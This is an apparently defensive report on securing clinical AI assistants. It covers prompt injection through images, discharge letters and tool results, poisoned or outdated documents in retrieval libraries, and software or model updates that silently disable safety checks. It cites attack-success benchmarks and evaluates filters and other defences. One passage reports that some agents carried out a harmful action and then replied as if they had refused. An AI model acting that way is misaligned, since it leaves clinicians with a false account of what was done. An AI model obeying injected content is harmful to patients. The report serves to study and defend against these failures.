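In an earlier study, *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) did use content that a hospital might import. They showed four models images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT and ultrasound scans, photographs of skin and microscope slides. They point out that hospitals often receive images from outside providers, sometimes on an unprotected disc. Some of their 594 attacks used barely noticeable text in the image, and others changed the written prompt.

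GPT-4o missed 22% of the lesions without an attack and 89% with one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate rose from 17% to 57%, and Claude 3 Opus and Reka Core also got much worse. Asking a second copy of the model to look for malicious content and correct the first answer did not solve the problem. A prompt that stressed ethical behaviour cut successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but did not help the other three models.

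Developers have since replaced all four models, so these figures are weak evidence about a tool a clinic would buy today. Even without an attack, the models missed too many lesions for anyone to rely on them.

### Injection resistance in newer models

Newer models resist injected instructions better than older ones. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with several partners, including the UK AI Security Institute. The benchmark contains attacks hidden in tool results and other outside content. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

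OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% for Astra after 15 attempts and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate is not directly comparable with Opus 5's, which is about a quarter as high, because OpenAI and Anthropic used different sets of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0% on Anthropic's set, compared with 27.0% on OpenAI's.

Attacks in tool content are still harder to defend against than attacks in a user's messages. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and on 3.77% of indirect ones. With Astra, the success rate of indirect attacks fell to 0.21% in OpenAI's internal tests.

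All these rates depend heavily on the attacker. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%. The ranking of models also depends on the test. In OpenAI's indirect tests, attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 2.94% of the time, slightly less often than attacks on Sol. On the Gray Swan benchmark as Anthropic ran it, Luna was far weaker, with an attack success rate of 43.9% after 15 attempts.

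A model's resistance to injected instructions also varies with the task. Without extra safeguards, 0.45% of attack attempts against Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in a coding test, and 29.7% succeeded in a browser test. The two tests used different attackers, but the wide gap is still a good reason not to assume that a model that resists injections in code will resist them in patient records. The Gray Swan scenarios test for harms such as data theft, data destruction and unauthorised payments, and neither company lists unsafe medical advice among them.

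The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser environments when Anthropic's strongest safeguards were switched on. This result is more encouraging, but zero in 129 is still compatible with a true failure rate of around 2% of environments. It also applies to the whole product rather than the model alone, since the safeguards include a filter on incoming text and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The Decoder adds that OpenAI conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

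The medical part of Chen and colleagues' benchmark appears to come closest to repeating the medical tests on newer models. In it, a user makes a legitimate request while a third party tries to redirect the agent, and a program then checks the simulated environment to see whether the attacker achieved their goal. Attacks succeeded 19.1% of the time against GPT-5.5, 37.5% against GPT-5.4, 49.1% against Gemini 3 Pro, 51.7% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 65.9% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

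These rates are for strong attacks, because Chen and colleagues kept only attacks that had already worked on another model, such as GPT-5.1. The agents also ran in different software frameworks, which accounts for some of the differences. Even so, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about twice as often in medicine as they did on average across the 14 domains (25.2%). The comparison did not include Opus 5 or Astra, so whether their resistance carries over to medical work is largely a guess.

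Chen and colleagues also found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits frequently carried out a harmful action and then refused the request in their reply. A nurse who read only the reply would think the agent had not acted.

### Filtering what a tool returns

A clinic can also filter tool content before the model reads it. The strictest filter is a schema, which defines the fields a result may contain and the type of value each may hold. If the laboratory tool can return only a test code, a number, a unit and a date, nobody can hide a sentence in the eGFR field. This filter takes little computation and behaves the same way every time, so clinics have little reason not to use it for structured data.

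But a schema checks a value's form, not whether it is true. FHIR has a standard status code for a prescription that someone has stopped, and if the other hospital's system sends that code for warfarin by mistake, the value is still valid. A schema also can't do much with a discharge letter, because the useful part is the prose. Discarding all free text would remove any instruction hidden in a note, but it would also remove clinical information, such as the patient's mention of black stools last week.

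For free text, a program or another model can remove suspicious passages, or a detector can flag the whole document. Developers can also train the model to rank instructions by source, so that the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks tool content. Sakib and colleagues compared examples of these approaches on 591 questions from US medical licensing exams. They inserted one passage promoting a particular wrong answer into each patient description. Two of the eight types of passage contained instructions to the model, and the other six were written to persuade it. The attack's success rate is the share of questions that the system answered correctly without the passage but answered with the attacker's choice once it was added.

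The table shows the results for MDAgents running on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. MDAgents gives each case to either one model or a team of models. The last column shows how many questions the Llama version answered correctly without an attack.

| Defence | Attack success, Qwen | Attack success, Llama | Accuracy without attack, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% | 81.4% |
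| Warning in the prompt | 18.7% | 61.1% | 78.8% |
| Markers around the record | 27.8% | 62.0% | 80.2% |
| Detector (PromptGuard 2) | 18.7% | 36.3% | 81.4% |
| Removal of suspicious text (PromptArmor) | 15.0% | 23.9% | 80.4% |
| Trained resistance (Meta-SecAlign) | not tested | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| Check against the patient's findings | 3.7% | 7.4% | 81.2% |

Markers around the record did not help. The team of models gave little protection either, because every member read the same altered record. The detector helped, but the system gave no answer when the detector flagged a record. Failing closed this way is reasonable on an exam question, but in a clinic it would leave the nurse without the assistant whenever a harmless letter triggered the detector. PromptArmor did better, and accuracy with Llama fell by about one point.

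Trained resistance had the most surprising result. Meta-SecAlign cut attack success by only six points, and accuracy fell by nearly 20. Judging by the figures for Astra, other training methods may well do better. But such training teaches a model which instructions to follow, and most of the passages in this test contained no instruction.

The other filters also failed here. For MDAgents, the best existing defence against each attack stopped both kinds of instruction, but a note that claimed the backing of an expert team still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. A detector that looks for commands finds none in such a note, which reads like the assessments doctors write every day, or in an even more ordinary entry such as "Anticoagulant stopped".

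Summarising the letter first would not help much either. A summary may drop an instruction, but the model writing it still has to read that instruction and may follow it. A faithful summary would also repeat that the anticoagulant had been stopped, perhaps without the date that would have made the nurse suspicious.

Detectors also vary a lot in quality. In Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an older set of safeguards cut attack success only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set cut it to 1.4%. For Opus 5 in the coding test, probes that inspect tool results reduced successful attempts from 0.56% to 0.18%. With the same probes, slightly fewer attempts succeeded against Mythos 5, but they did so in 11 of 40 scenarios instead of 8. Attackers have an advantage if they can see how a filter responds, and *NetInjectBench* (2026) cites work in which attacks got past several defences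 by adapting to them.

### Checking claims against the patient's findings

Sakib and colleagues based their own defence, in the last row of the table, on a test of models that had followed an injected passage. They showed the model the passage again and asked whether the patient's findings supported it. The model rejected the passage in 84–89% of these cases. It had enough medical knowledge to spot the problem, but did not apply that knowledge while answering the question.

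Their system therefore adds a separate check after the first answer. A model sorts each sentence of the record into observations, such as symptoms and test results, and interpretations, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If any interpretation bears on the answer, another step compares every interpretation with the observations and medical knowledge. The system deletes any interpretation that fails this comparison and answers the question again.

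This works well against a note that recommends the wrong treatment, but it takes the observations as true. If the letter wrongly says that the patient has stopped taking warfarin, that statement could easily count as an observation and serve as evidence that ibuprofen is acceptable. Nothing in the letter is inconsistent, so careful reading cannot reveal the error. The assistant needs a source independent of the letter, such as the pharmacy's dispensing data or the patient herself.

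Provenance labels and designs such as CaMeL, which limit what untrusted data may influence, rely on a statement's source rather than its wording. A simpler precaution is to require a clinician's approval for high-impact actions, as Goh and colleagues recommend. Applied to the medication list, as they suggest, this would stop the assistant from changing the list by itself and then ordering the drug. The approval helps only if the clinician asks the patient whether she still takes warfarin, because a clinician who just reads the same letter will approve the mistake.

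## How can retrieved documents make unsafe advice look compliant?

A misleading page in the clinic's guideline library can affect every patient whose question leads the tool to retrieve it, while a misleading discharge letter affects only one patient. The tool also cites the page, which makes the answer look well supported.

### From a question to a page in the input

Most of the work of retrieval happens before the nurse asks anything. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a typical system, which works roughly as follows:

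1. Software cuts each document into short passages called chunks.
2. An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software stores the vectors in an index.
3. When a question arrives, the same model converts it into a vector, and the search picks the chunks with the most similar vectors. A common measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction.
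4. A second model, the reranker, compares the question with these candidates more carefully and keeps the best few.
5. The orchestration puts the text of those chunks into the model's input next to the question, and the model writes its answer.

The search ranks chunks by how closely they resemble the question, not by whether they are true, current or suitable for the patient. The nurse asked about a sore knee and didn't mention warfarin, so an old page on ibuprofen for sore knees may well rank above the current page on painkillers for people who take anticoagulants.

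Splitting documents into chunks adds another risk. Mu and colleagues warn that very small chunks can break up the meaning of a text. If one chunk of a page recommends ibuprofen and the next lists the exceptions for patients who take warfarin or have kidney disease, the search may return only the recommendation.

According to Mu and colleagues, a planted text must resemble the question closely enough for the search to return it and be misleading enough to override what the model learned in training. An outdated pain guideline can meet both conditions without an attacker, because doctors wrote it to answer that question.

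### Correct citations to unsuitable sources

Developers often tell a medical assistant to answer only from cited sources so that it makes up less. Code can check that each citation points to a page the search returned, and an LLM judge can check that the page supports the sentence that cites it. Both checks compare the answer only with the retrieved pages. If page 4 of a pain guideline says a short course of ibuprofen is acceptable, an answer that repeats this and cites page 4 passes, even if the patient takes another drug that makes ibuprofen unsafe.

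A retrieved page can cause this in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

**The page contains instructions to the model**, such as an instruction to leave out warnings. This is indirect prompt injection, as in the discharge letter, and the same filters and training can help.

**The page contains false statements.** An attacker may have planted them, or they may come from a retracted trial or an outdated guideline. The attacks in *MPIB*, the medical benchmark, include documents that present old findings as the latest update, extend a result from a small subgroup to everyone, or cite studies that don't exist. Two physicians rated a sample of 100 generated passages from the benchmark at an average of 4.19 out of 5 for clinical plausibility, so a busy nurse would probably not notice anything odd.

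**The guideline is sound but applies to other patients.** Ibuprofen is a reasonable choice for many adults with a sore knee, and the clinic's current guideline may rightly say so. Checking the guideline for errors won't show whether ibuprofen is safe for this patient, so the assistant has to compare the guideline with the patient's medication list and eGFR.

### Do models trust clinical language too much?

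*Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* (Mahmud Omar and colleagues, The Lancet Digital Health, 2026) examined how a false claim's setting affects whether models accept it. According to Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*, the researchers gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing medical misinformation. Some came from social media, some were real discharge notes with one false recommendation added, and some were invented cases that physicians had approved.

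The models accepted the misinformation about a third of the time. They accepted about 9% of false claims in casual, Reddit-style language and 46% in discharge notes. One false claim in a discharge note was that patients should drink cold milk every day for bleeding in the oesophagus. Omar attributes the difference to whether a claim sounds like something a trustworthy source would say.

That explanation is plausible, but the gap may have other causes too. Live Science says the researchers presented "the exact same claim" in both styles, and Science-Based Medicine describes the comparison similarly. However, a Lancet text reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center describes separate collections of discharge notes, simulated cases and social media posts. If the claims differed between collections, differences in content may explain some of the gap. For instance, myths that circulate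 on Reddit are more likely to have been debunked somewhere in a model's training text.

Accounts also differ on how appeals to authority affect models. Live Science reports that models were less likely to accept a claim when the prompt said a senior clinician endorsed it. HealthManagement.org's summary, *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*, says that appeals to authority increased acceptance in the pooled results, although most other fallacies reduced it. It adds that larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, with exceptions.

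The study put the false claims in the prompt, so it did not test retrieval. Its result still matters for a guideline library because nearly every page uses the formal style in which the models accepted the most errors.

### MPIB and the Clinical Harm Event Rate

MPIB tests both harmful documents and direct injection through the user's question. Of its 9,697 items, 644 contain direct attacks and 582 contain attacks in documents. The other 87% are ordinary or borderline medical questions, which help to show how much a defence impairs normal use.

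An LLM judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, rates the harm in each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical or catastrophic). The Clinical Harm Event Rate is the share of attacked items whose answers could cause serious harm (a score of 3 or more). The attack success rate also counts moderately misleading answers (a score of 2).

The main experiment tested 13 open models, with 67 direct attacks and 64 document attacks for each combination of model and defence. Without a defence, the harm rate ranged from 64.2% to 98.5% for direct attacks and from 1.6% to 64.1% for document attacks. The table shows the document results for five models. A hardened prompt instructs the model to prioritise system instructions over retrieved text. Document cleaning uses a small model to neutralise instructions in the retrieved pages, and the combined defence also rewrites the user's message.

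| Model | Attack success, no defence | Harm rate, no defence | Harm rate, hardened prompt | Harm rate, document cleaning | Harm rate, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 53.1% | 7.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.4% | 37.5% | 39.1% | 32.8% | 34.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 56.2% | 26.6% | 10.9% | 15.6% | 9.4% |
| Meditron-70B | 81.2% | 53.1% | 48.4% | 42.2% | 37.5% |
| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 92.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% | 75.0% | 64.1% |

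No defence worked best for every model, and document cleaning made MMed-Llama worse. Some differences also involve very few answers, such as Qwen's fall from 7.8% to 1.6%, which is a change from five answers to one. The combined defence helped Meditron-70B but raised its refusals of harmless questions from 16.0% to 33.6%, which would be hard to accept in a clinic.

Against direct attacks, a small model that rewrites the user's message to remove suspicious instructions most often gave the lowest harm rate, but no combination of model and defence brought the rate below 50.7%. Rewriting also made Llama-3.1-8B's answers harmful in 14 cases where they had been safe without the defence, because it removed clinical details and left the injected text in place.

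The last three models in the table have medical training, but they don't look any safer. Across all 13 models, the harm rate for document attacks without defenses averaged about 15% for general models and 43% for medically tuned ones. Part of this gap arises because MPIB counts an answer as harmful when the judge's reply doesn't fit the required format. This rule is cautious, but it can count a formatting problem as medical harm.

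MPIB's alternative figures imply that the judge's verdicts were unreadable for 15 of the 17 answers counted in MedGemma-27B's 26.6%. The model's improvement under the defences may therefore come mostly from the judge giving more readable verdicts. Without the unreadable verdicts, the averages are roughly 14% for general models and 30% for medically tuned ones, so the difference is smaller but still present.

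The choice of judge matters even more. Qwen-2.5-72B, the main judge, found serious harm in 59.7% of its own answers to direct attacks, counting only answers with readable verdicts. Two other judges found none. Two physicians who scored 300 answers agreed 97.3% of the time on whether harm was serious, which shows that people can apply the scale consistently but not that the LLM judge applies it as they do. The absolute rates are therefore poor estimates of danger to patients.

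### Why attack success and harm diverge

Without a defence, 59.4% of document attacks on Qwen-2.5-32B succeeded, but the harm rate was 1.6%. Answers that scored exactly 2 account for the entire difference of 57.8 percentage points.

According to MPIB, moderate scores for document attacks often reflect changes in framing, citation or formatting. In the warfarin example, a planted page might lead the assistant to call an old review "the latest guidance" but still tell the nurse to avoid NSAIDs. That answer is misleading, but the patient doesn't get ibuprofen. Direct attacks more often produce a specific treatment, dose or triage decision, so when they succeed, the answer is usually bad enough to count as serious harm.

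A defence can also move the measures in opposite directions. With document cleaning, attack success on MedGemma-4B rose from 64.1% to 65.6%, while the harm rate fell from 21.9% to 18.8%. These changes amount to only one or two answers, but a buyer should ask for both numbers because a filter could stop many attacks that merely change a citation and still miss the few that lead to a dangerous dose.

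MPIB uses different questions for attacks in the user's message and attacks in documents, so its results don't show that documents are the safer route. Its direct attacks are on medication and emergency triage, where a bad answer is likely to be dangerous, while its document attacks are on general information and guidelines. None of the document attacks falls into its medication and dosing category, where the clinic's ibuprofen problem would belong.

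In a small additional test of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, MPIB found no seriously harmful answers from either model to any of the 64 document attacks, though a true rate of up to about 5% could still produce that result. The judge classified about 80% of each model's answers as refusals, but also counted 40.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 54.7% of Gemini's as successful attacks. At least a fifth of GPT-5.5's answers must have received both labels, so "attack success" here includes some refusals.

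All these rates also apply only once the search has returned the harmful document. They don't measure how hard it would be to get a page into a clinic's library.

### Keeping bad documents out of the library

The simplest protection is to let the assistant search only documents that a named person has approved. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, consider it impractical to verify every document in a large or constantly changing collection. That is true of the web, but a clinic with a few hundred guideline pages can have someone read them all.

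A digital signature lets the indexing program detect changes made to a page after its approval. The approver's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The indexing program recomputes the fingerprint and rejects the file if it doesn't match the signed one, so changing an eGFR threshold from 30 to 20 would invalidate the signature. This works only if the approver was right, nobody has stolen the key and no other program can write to the index. The last condition is easy to overlook because the model reads chunks from the index, which the signature doesn't cover.

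An old document can still have a valid signature, so the clinic also needs a review date for each document and a rule that the search skips any document past its date. The search should also skip documents with no date. This works only if someone sets sensible dates and withdraws a document early when important new evidence appears.

A retraction check compares the identifiers of research papers with a list of retracted papers. It works quite well for a retracted trial in the library, but it won't catch a guideline that relied on that trial unless the program also checks the guideline's references. Even then, a clinician has to decide whether the recommendation stands.

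The argument for these controls is based on how they work rather than on attack rates measured in clinics. They also don't protect against a retrieved page that is accurate and current but wrong for the patient.

### Answering from each document separately

If the library may contain planted pages, a system can have the model answer from each retrieved document separately and then combine the answers by voting. A planted page can then affect only one vote, which helps as long as enough of the retrieved documents are sound and contain the answer. RobustRAG is one method of this kind.

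Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, tested RobustRAG with five poisoned texts per question. The undefended system answered none of the questions correctly, and RobustRAG raised accuracy to between 53.0% and 63.2% on three question sets.

Jiao and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten retrieved texts, three of them poisoned. On Llama-2-13B, it cut attack success from 68–74% to 20–33%. On GPT-4o, it made almost no difference, as attacks succeeded 24–30% of the time with it and 22–32% without it. With five poisoned texts, attacks on Llama succeeded 62–76% of the time despite RobustRAG's voting.

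These tests used general questions with short factual answers. Medical advice often depends on several documents together, which makes voting riskier. Suppose three pages about pain recommend ibuprofen and one page about kidney disease forbids it at an eGFR below 30. All four pages are correct, but a majority vote would favor ibuprofen even for a patient whose eGFR is below 30.

### Filtering documents after the search

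Other defences try to remove planted texts after the search, before the model answers. Cheng and colleagues' filter, RAGuard, first retrieves three times as many texts as the model needs, to make it more likely that some are sound. It then scores each text for awkward writing. A small language model estimates the probability *p* of each word given the words before it, and the score is the average of −log *p*, which is higher for more surprising text.

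RAGuard scores the two halves of each text separately. It removes a text if either half scores unusually high, if the two scores are unusually far apart, or if the text is suspiciously similar to the question. It sets its limits from 1,000 randomly chosen texts in the collection.

Across five question sets and four attacks, RAGuard missed 0.1% to 8.5% of poisoned texts and wrongly removed 1.9% to 9.9% of clean ones. Accuracy stayed at 97% or higher. Cheng and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee, but it multiplies the miss rates of the three tests as if the tests were independent, and a fluent, well-disguised text could easily pass all three.

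GuardRAG looks for groups of texts that agree too closely. An attacker often plants several pages that support the same false answer, and these tend to have similar vectors. GuardRAG retrieves ten texts, removes near-duplicates and sorts the rest into clusters. It then gives each cluster of three or more a suspicion score:

relevance to the question × log(number of texts + 1) ÷ average distance from the cluster's centre

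The filter removes the cluster with the highest score. In a test with five poisoned texts per question, this cut attack success on GPT-4o from 23–40% to 0–8%. In a separate test, an attacker who knew the method and spread out the poisoned texts succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without the filter.

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) describes a related method called RAGDefender. When poisoned texts outnumbered clean ones four to one, RAGDefender reduced attack success on Gemini from 89% to 2%, while RobustRAG reduced it only to 69%. RAGDefender was also about 12 times faster than RobustRAG because it doesn't need extra calls to a language model.

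The experiments above did not test any of these three filters on medical material, where documents can agree simply because they give the same sound advice. A national guideline, a drug label and the clinic's own page may all warn against NSAIDs with warfarin in similar words. GuardRAG treats such similarity as a sign of a coordinated attack. Jiao and colleagues measured this problem on general questions and found that accuracy without any attack fell from 90% to 72% when sound sources paraphrased one another.

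RAGDefender may have the same weakness. For simple questions, it sorts the retrieved texts into two groups and estimates the number of poisoned texts from the size of one group. If more than half of the texts share most of the key terms, its formula counts the larger group as poisoned. Four correct pages about warfarin, NSAIDs and bleeding could meet that condition.

### An outdated pain guideline

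Suppose the clinic's old pain guideline allows a short course of ibuprofen at an eGFR above 20. The clinic has replaced it with one that forbids NSAIDs below 30, but the old file is still in the library. When the nurse asks about the sore knee, the search returns the old page along with three current documents that warn against NSAIDs in similar terms.

RAGuard would probably keep the old page, because doctors wrote it in ordinary fluent prose. GuardRAG would also keep it, since it never removes just one text, but it might delete the three warnings. If it did, the assistant would have only the outdated advice, and its answer would still have a valid citation.

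A review date solves this problem with much less effort. When the clinic approves the new guideline, the librarian marks the old one as replaced. The search program excludes replaced and expired documents before it ranks anything, so the old page never reaches the model. If no current page remains, the assistant tells the nurse that it has no valid guideline and refers the question to a doctor. The clinic also has to delete the old chunks from the index, because removing the original file may leave them there.

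The date check fails if the same advice also appears in an undated document, such as training slides or an email that someone added to the library. It also can't help if the new guideline's general section recommends ibuprofen for knee pain and the search retrieves that section without the exceptions.

The clinic can guard against missing exceptions by attaching them to every chunk of the guideline as structured data, such as "not with warfarin if eGFR is below 30". Ordinary code can then compare these fields with the patient's record and withhold the recommendation, or add the warning, before the model writes anything. If the eGFR is missing, the code should treat the chunk as unsuitable until someone supplies a recent result.

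## How can a software or model change disable a check unnoticed?

The code that compares a guideline's exceptions with a patient's record works only if the record arrives in the form its developers expected. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, a software fault that involved no attacker or language model caused records to arrive in an unexpected form for nearly two and a half years before anyone noticed.

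The VA was replacing its old EHR with one from Oracle Health, one hospital at a time. Every drug has an identification number, and the new system sent the numbers of each patient's drugs to a shared database. When a doctor at a hospital still using the old system ordered a drug, software used those numbers to check for interactions and allergies. Case (2024) told Congress in *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case* that a coding error had changed the numbers of some mail-order prescriptions from October 2020 onwards. Patients received the right drugs, but hospitals on the old system checked new orders against the wrong drugs.

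Staff at one hospital noticed an incorrect result on 31 March 2023, and Oracle Health corrected the code a week later. It did not correct the numbers already in the database, so the data for about 120,000 patients was still wrong in February 2024. The original tests had checked whether data reached the shared database, but nobody had verified that it was accurate when the older hospitals used it.

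The same fault would defeat the clinic's policy gate. If the patient's warfarin reaches the gate labeled with a vitamin's number, the gate finds no warfarin, allows the ibuprofen and logs the check as completed.

Missing data can also disable a check unnoticed. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* describes a VA clinician who had chosen to be notified only of abnormal test results. One laboratory test had no cut-off for "abnormal" on file, so the system did not flag an abnormal result and the clinician missed it.

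Hospitals have had such problems for years. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* quotes a 2016 analysis by Wright and others, who found signs that malfunctions in clinical alert software were widespread and that hospitals' testing and monitoring did not catch them before they reached users. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists software releases and changes in hospital policy among the causes of such malfunctions. A medical LLM tool relies on the same kind of data and adds several parts that can also change.

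### A new version of the model

A clinic that uses a vendor's model often requests it by a general name, and the vendor decides which version responds. A new version can lack a behavior that the clinic relied on.

Medical disclaimers are the best-measured example. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 language models released between 2022 and 2025 the same 500 commonly searched health questions, three times each. They counted only explicit statements that the model is not qualified to give medical advice. The average disclaimer rate fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

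The 2022 figure is a weak baseline because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate also depends heavily on what counts as a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, but *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* did, and reports a disclaimer or referral in 99% of answers.

Results for images are even harder to reconcile. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers when the November 2024 version of GPT-4o interpreted mammograms, but *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues' overall figure of 1.05% for images in 2025 also conflicts with their own data, in which the rates for that year's four models average about 10%.

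So the size of the decline is uncertain, and Sharma and colleagues could not determine its cause because the developers do not publish how these behaviours arise. Still, on this test, a clinic that moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would have gone from disclaimers in 16.5% of answers to none, and no program would have reported an error. Disclaimers would have done little for the patient on warfarin in any case. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medication safety and drug interactions.

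Developers can have code add a disclaimer instead of relying on the model to write it. *Safety Architecture* describes a search assistant for patients of the Belgian hospital ZOL in which the application appends a fixed disclaimer to every answer after the model has finished, so a new model can't remove it. The document names no author, so it may not be the hospital's own account. The disclaimer does not make a wrong dose safe, however, and the assistant's LLM judge has instructions to reject dosage information even when a disclaimer follows.

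An update can also change the effect of a check's cut-off. The ZOL assistant withholds answers with a similarity score below 0.45, a value its developers calibrated for the current embedding model. Another embedding model would produce different scores, so the same cut-off might let weak answers through even though nobody had changed the check.

### Prompts, routers and settings

Staff can unintentionally remove warnings from a model's answers by editing its prompt. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* tested GPT-4o on questions about Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness. The model included a disclaimer or a reminder to consult a professional in 1.3% of its answers under one prompt and roughly 70% under another.

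Accepting a new type of input can have a similar effect. According to *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 included a disclaimer in every text-only answer about low back pain but in none of its answers to questions with images. Only five questions had images, but a clinic that starts accepting photographs should still repeat its safety tests using photographs.

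A prompt edit can also break a check that depends on the layout of an answer. Suppose the output check inspects the text after the heading "Recommendation", and a colleague rewrites the prompt to make answers sound more natural. The model stops writing the heading, so the check receives empty text and finds no NSAID.

To save money, a clinic may add a router, a program that sends easy requests to a cheaper model. A request for "something for a sore knee" looks easy, but this patient's record makes it hard. The router may still send it to the cheaper model, which may follow the prompt's rules less reliably and may have different checks.

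In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI tools, switching an agent to another model can change which automatic checks run. Foundry groups these checks into guardrails, which customers assign to a model or an agent. According to Microsoft, a model gets a default guardrail unless the customer chooses another, and an agent without its own guardrail uses its model's. A clinic might write a strict guardrail for its main model and later switch the agent to a cheaper model. The agent will then run with the default guardrail unless somebody assigns the strict one to the new model too.

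Giving the agent its own guardrail can also remove protection, because the agent's guardrail entirely replaces the model's. In one of Microsoft's examples, the agent's guardrail has no control for violent content in tool calls, so the platform does not scan the calls or their results for it. Some checks do not work on agents, including a preview feature that tests whether an answer matches its sources. A customer can add that check to an agent's guardrail, but it will have no effect.

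Someone can also switch a check off. In the ZOL assistant, a setting turns off the LLM judge for demonstrations and during incidents. If nobody turns the judge back on, the assistant keeps answering and probably responds a little faster.

Finally, a hospital can lose checks when it changes suppliers. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* describes an emergency department whose hospital replaced the drug database behind its prescribing alerts. The new database was cheaper and was updated weekly instead of monthly, but it covered fewer drugs and had no alerts for drugs that are unsafe with a particular disease. The remaining alerts looked the same and appeared in the same place as before, so a doctor used to seeing warnings about kidney disease could easily have taken their absence to mean that a drug was safe.

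### Fallbacks, caches and timeouts

A fallback is the route the orchestration uses when the normal route fails. It runs rarely, so developers may not notice that it lacks a check.

LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to models from many vendors, had a fault of this kind. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-59822*, when a check of the caller's access key failed, a fallback path supplied an empty authorisation, and the request could still reach the tools behind the gateway. Exploiting the fault required an attacker, but the developers' own code introduced it. Version 1.84.0 fixed it.

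Another LiteLLM fault was in the feature that lets customers add their own safety checks as code. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026), the test route validated that code and isolated it from the rest of the server, but the live route did not. NixOS's *LiteLLM* lists the fix in version 1.82.0-stable. OSV rates the fault as low severity, partly because only a privileged user could exploit it. It is still a good reason to test the live route, because tests run only on the test route would have missed the fault.

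A cache, which stores answers for reuse without running the model again, can let an unsafe answer bypass a check added later. During a demonstration in June 2026, the ZOL assistant invented an ibuprofen dose for an 11-year-old by extending a brochure's dosing table past its last row. An automatic audit rated the answer as well supported because it cited the brochure. The developers added a guard against dosage claims, but a review then found that an unsafe answer already in the cache could skip the new guard.

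To prevent this, the orchestration can store the policy's version number with each cached answer and discard the answer when the policy changes. It should also run the output check on cached answers, using the current patient's data. Stored verdicts can become outdated in the same way. Cloudera's input judge assesses each unique sequence of messages only once, so a buyer should ask whether it reassesses old sequences after a rule change.

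Timeouts are the clearest case of a check that fails open by design. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, when the filter on its Azure OpenAI service is down or too slow, the service returns the answer unfiltered with status code 200, which means success. An error message in the field "content_filter_results" shows that the filter did not run, but a developer who checks only the status code will miss the failure. This filter looks for content such as hate, violence and self-harm, so a clinic would lose protection against a harmful reply to a suicidal patient, but its drug rules would be unaffected.

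Microsoft's older page *Content filtering* describes the same behaviour but calls the field "content_filter_result", without the final "s". If the service changed along with the documentation, a program that still looked for the old name would find no error and treat the answer as filtered.

Developers can also write code that fails open by accident. In an example from OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a second model checks whether an answer contains maths, which should be blocked. If the check returns no result, the code treats the answer as free of maths and lets it through. Another example on that page is meant to block maths homework, but its condition is reversed, so it triggers only when the question is not homework. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* has the correct version. These are short teaching examples, but developers copy such code. A single test with a homework question would expose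 the reversed condition.

### New tools, sub-agents and changed descriptions

A sub-agent is a model to which the main assistant can delegate part of a task. Whether the assistant's checks also cover its sub-agents depends on where the checks run, though developers may assume that they do. In OpenAI's toolkit, an input check runs only for the first agent in a chain and an output check runs only for the agent that produces the final answer, so neither check runs for an agent in the middle.

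A tool check runs only on the tools the developer has attached it to, and some built-in tools don't support it. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the effect. Input checks run alongside the model by default to save time, so an agent may already have used a tool before the check detects a problem.

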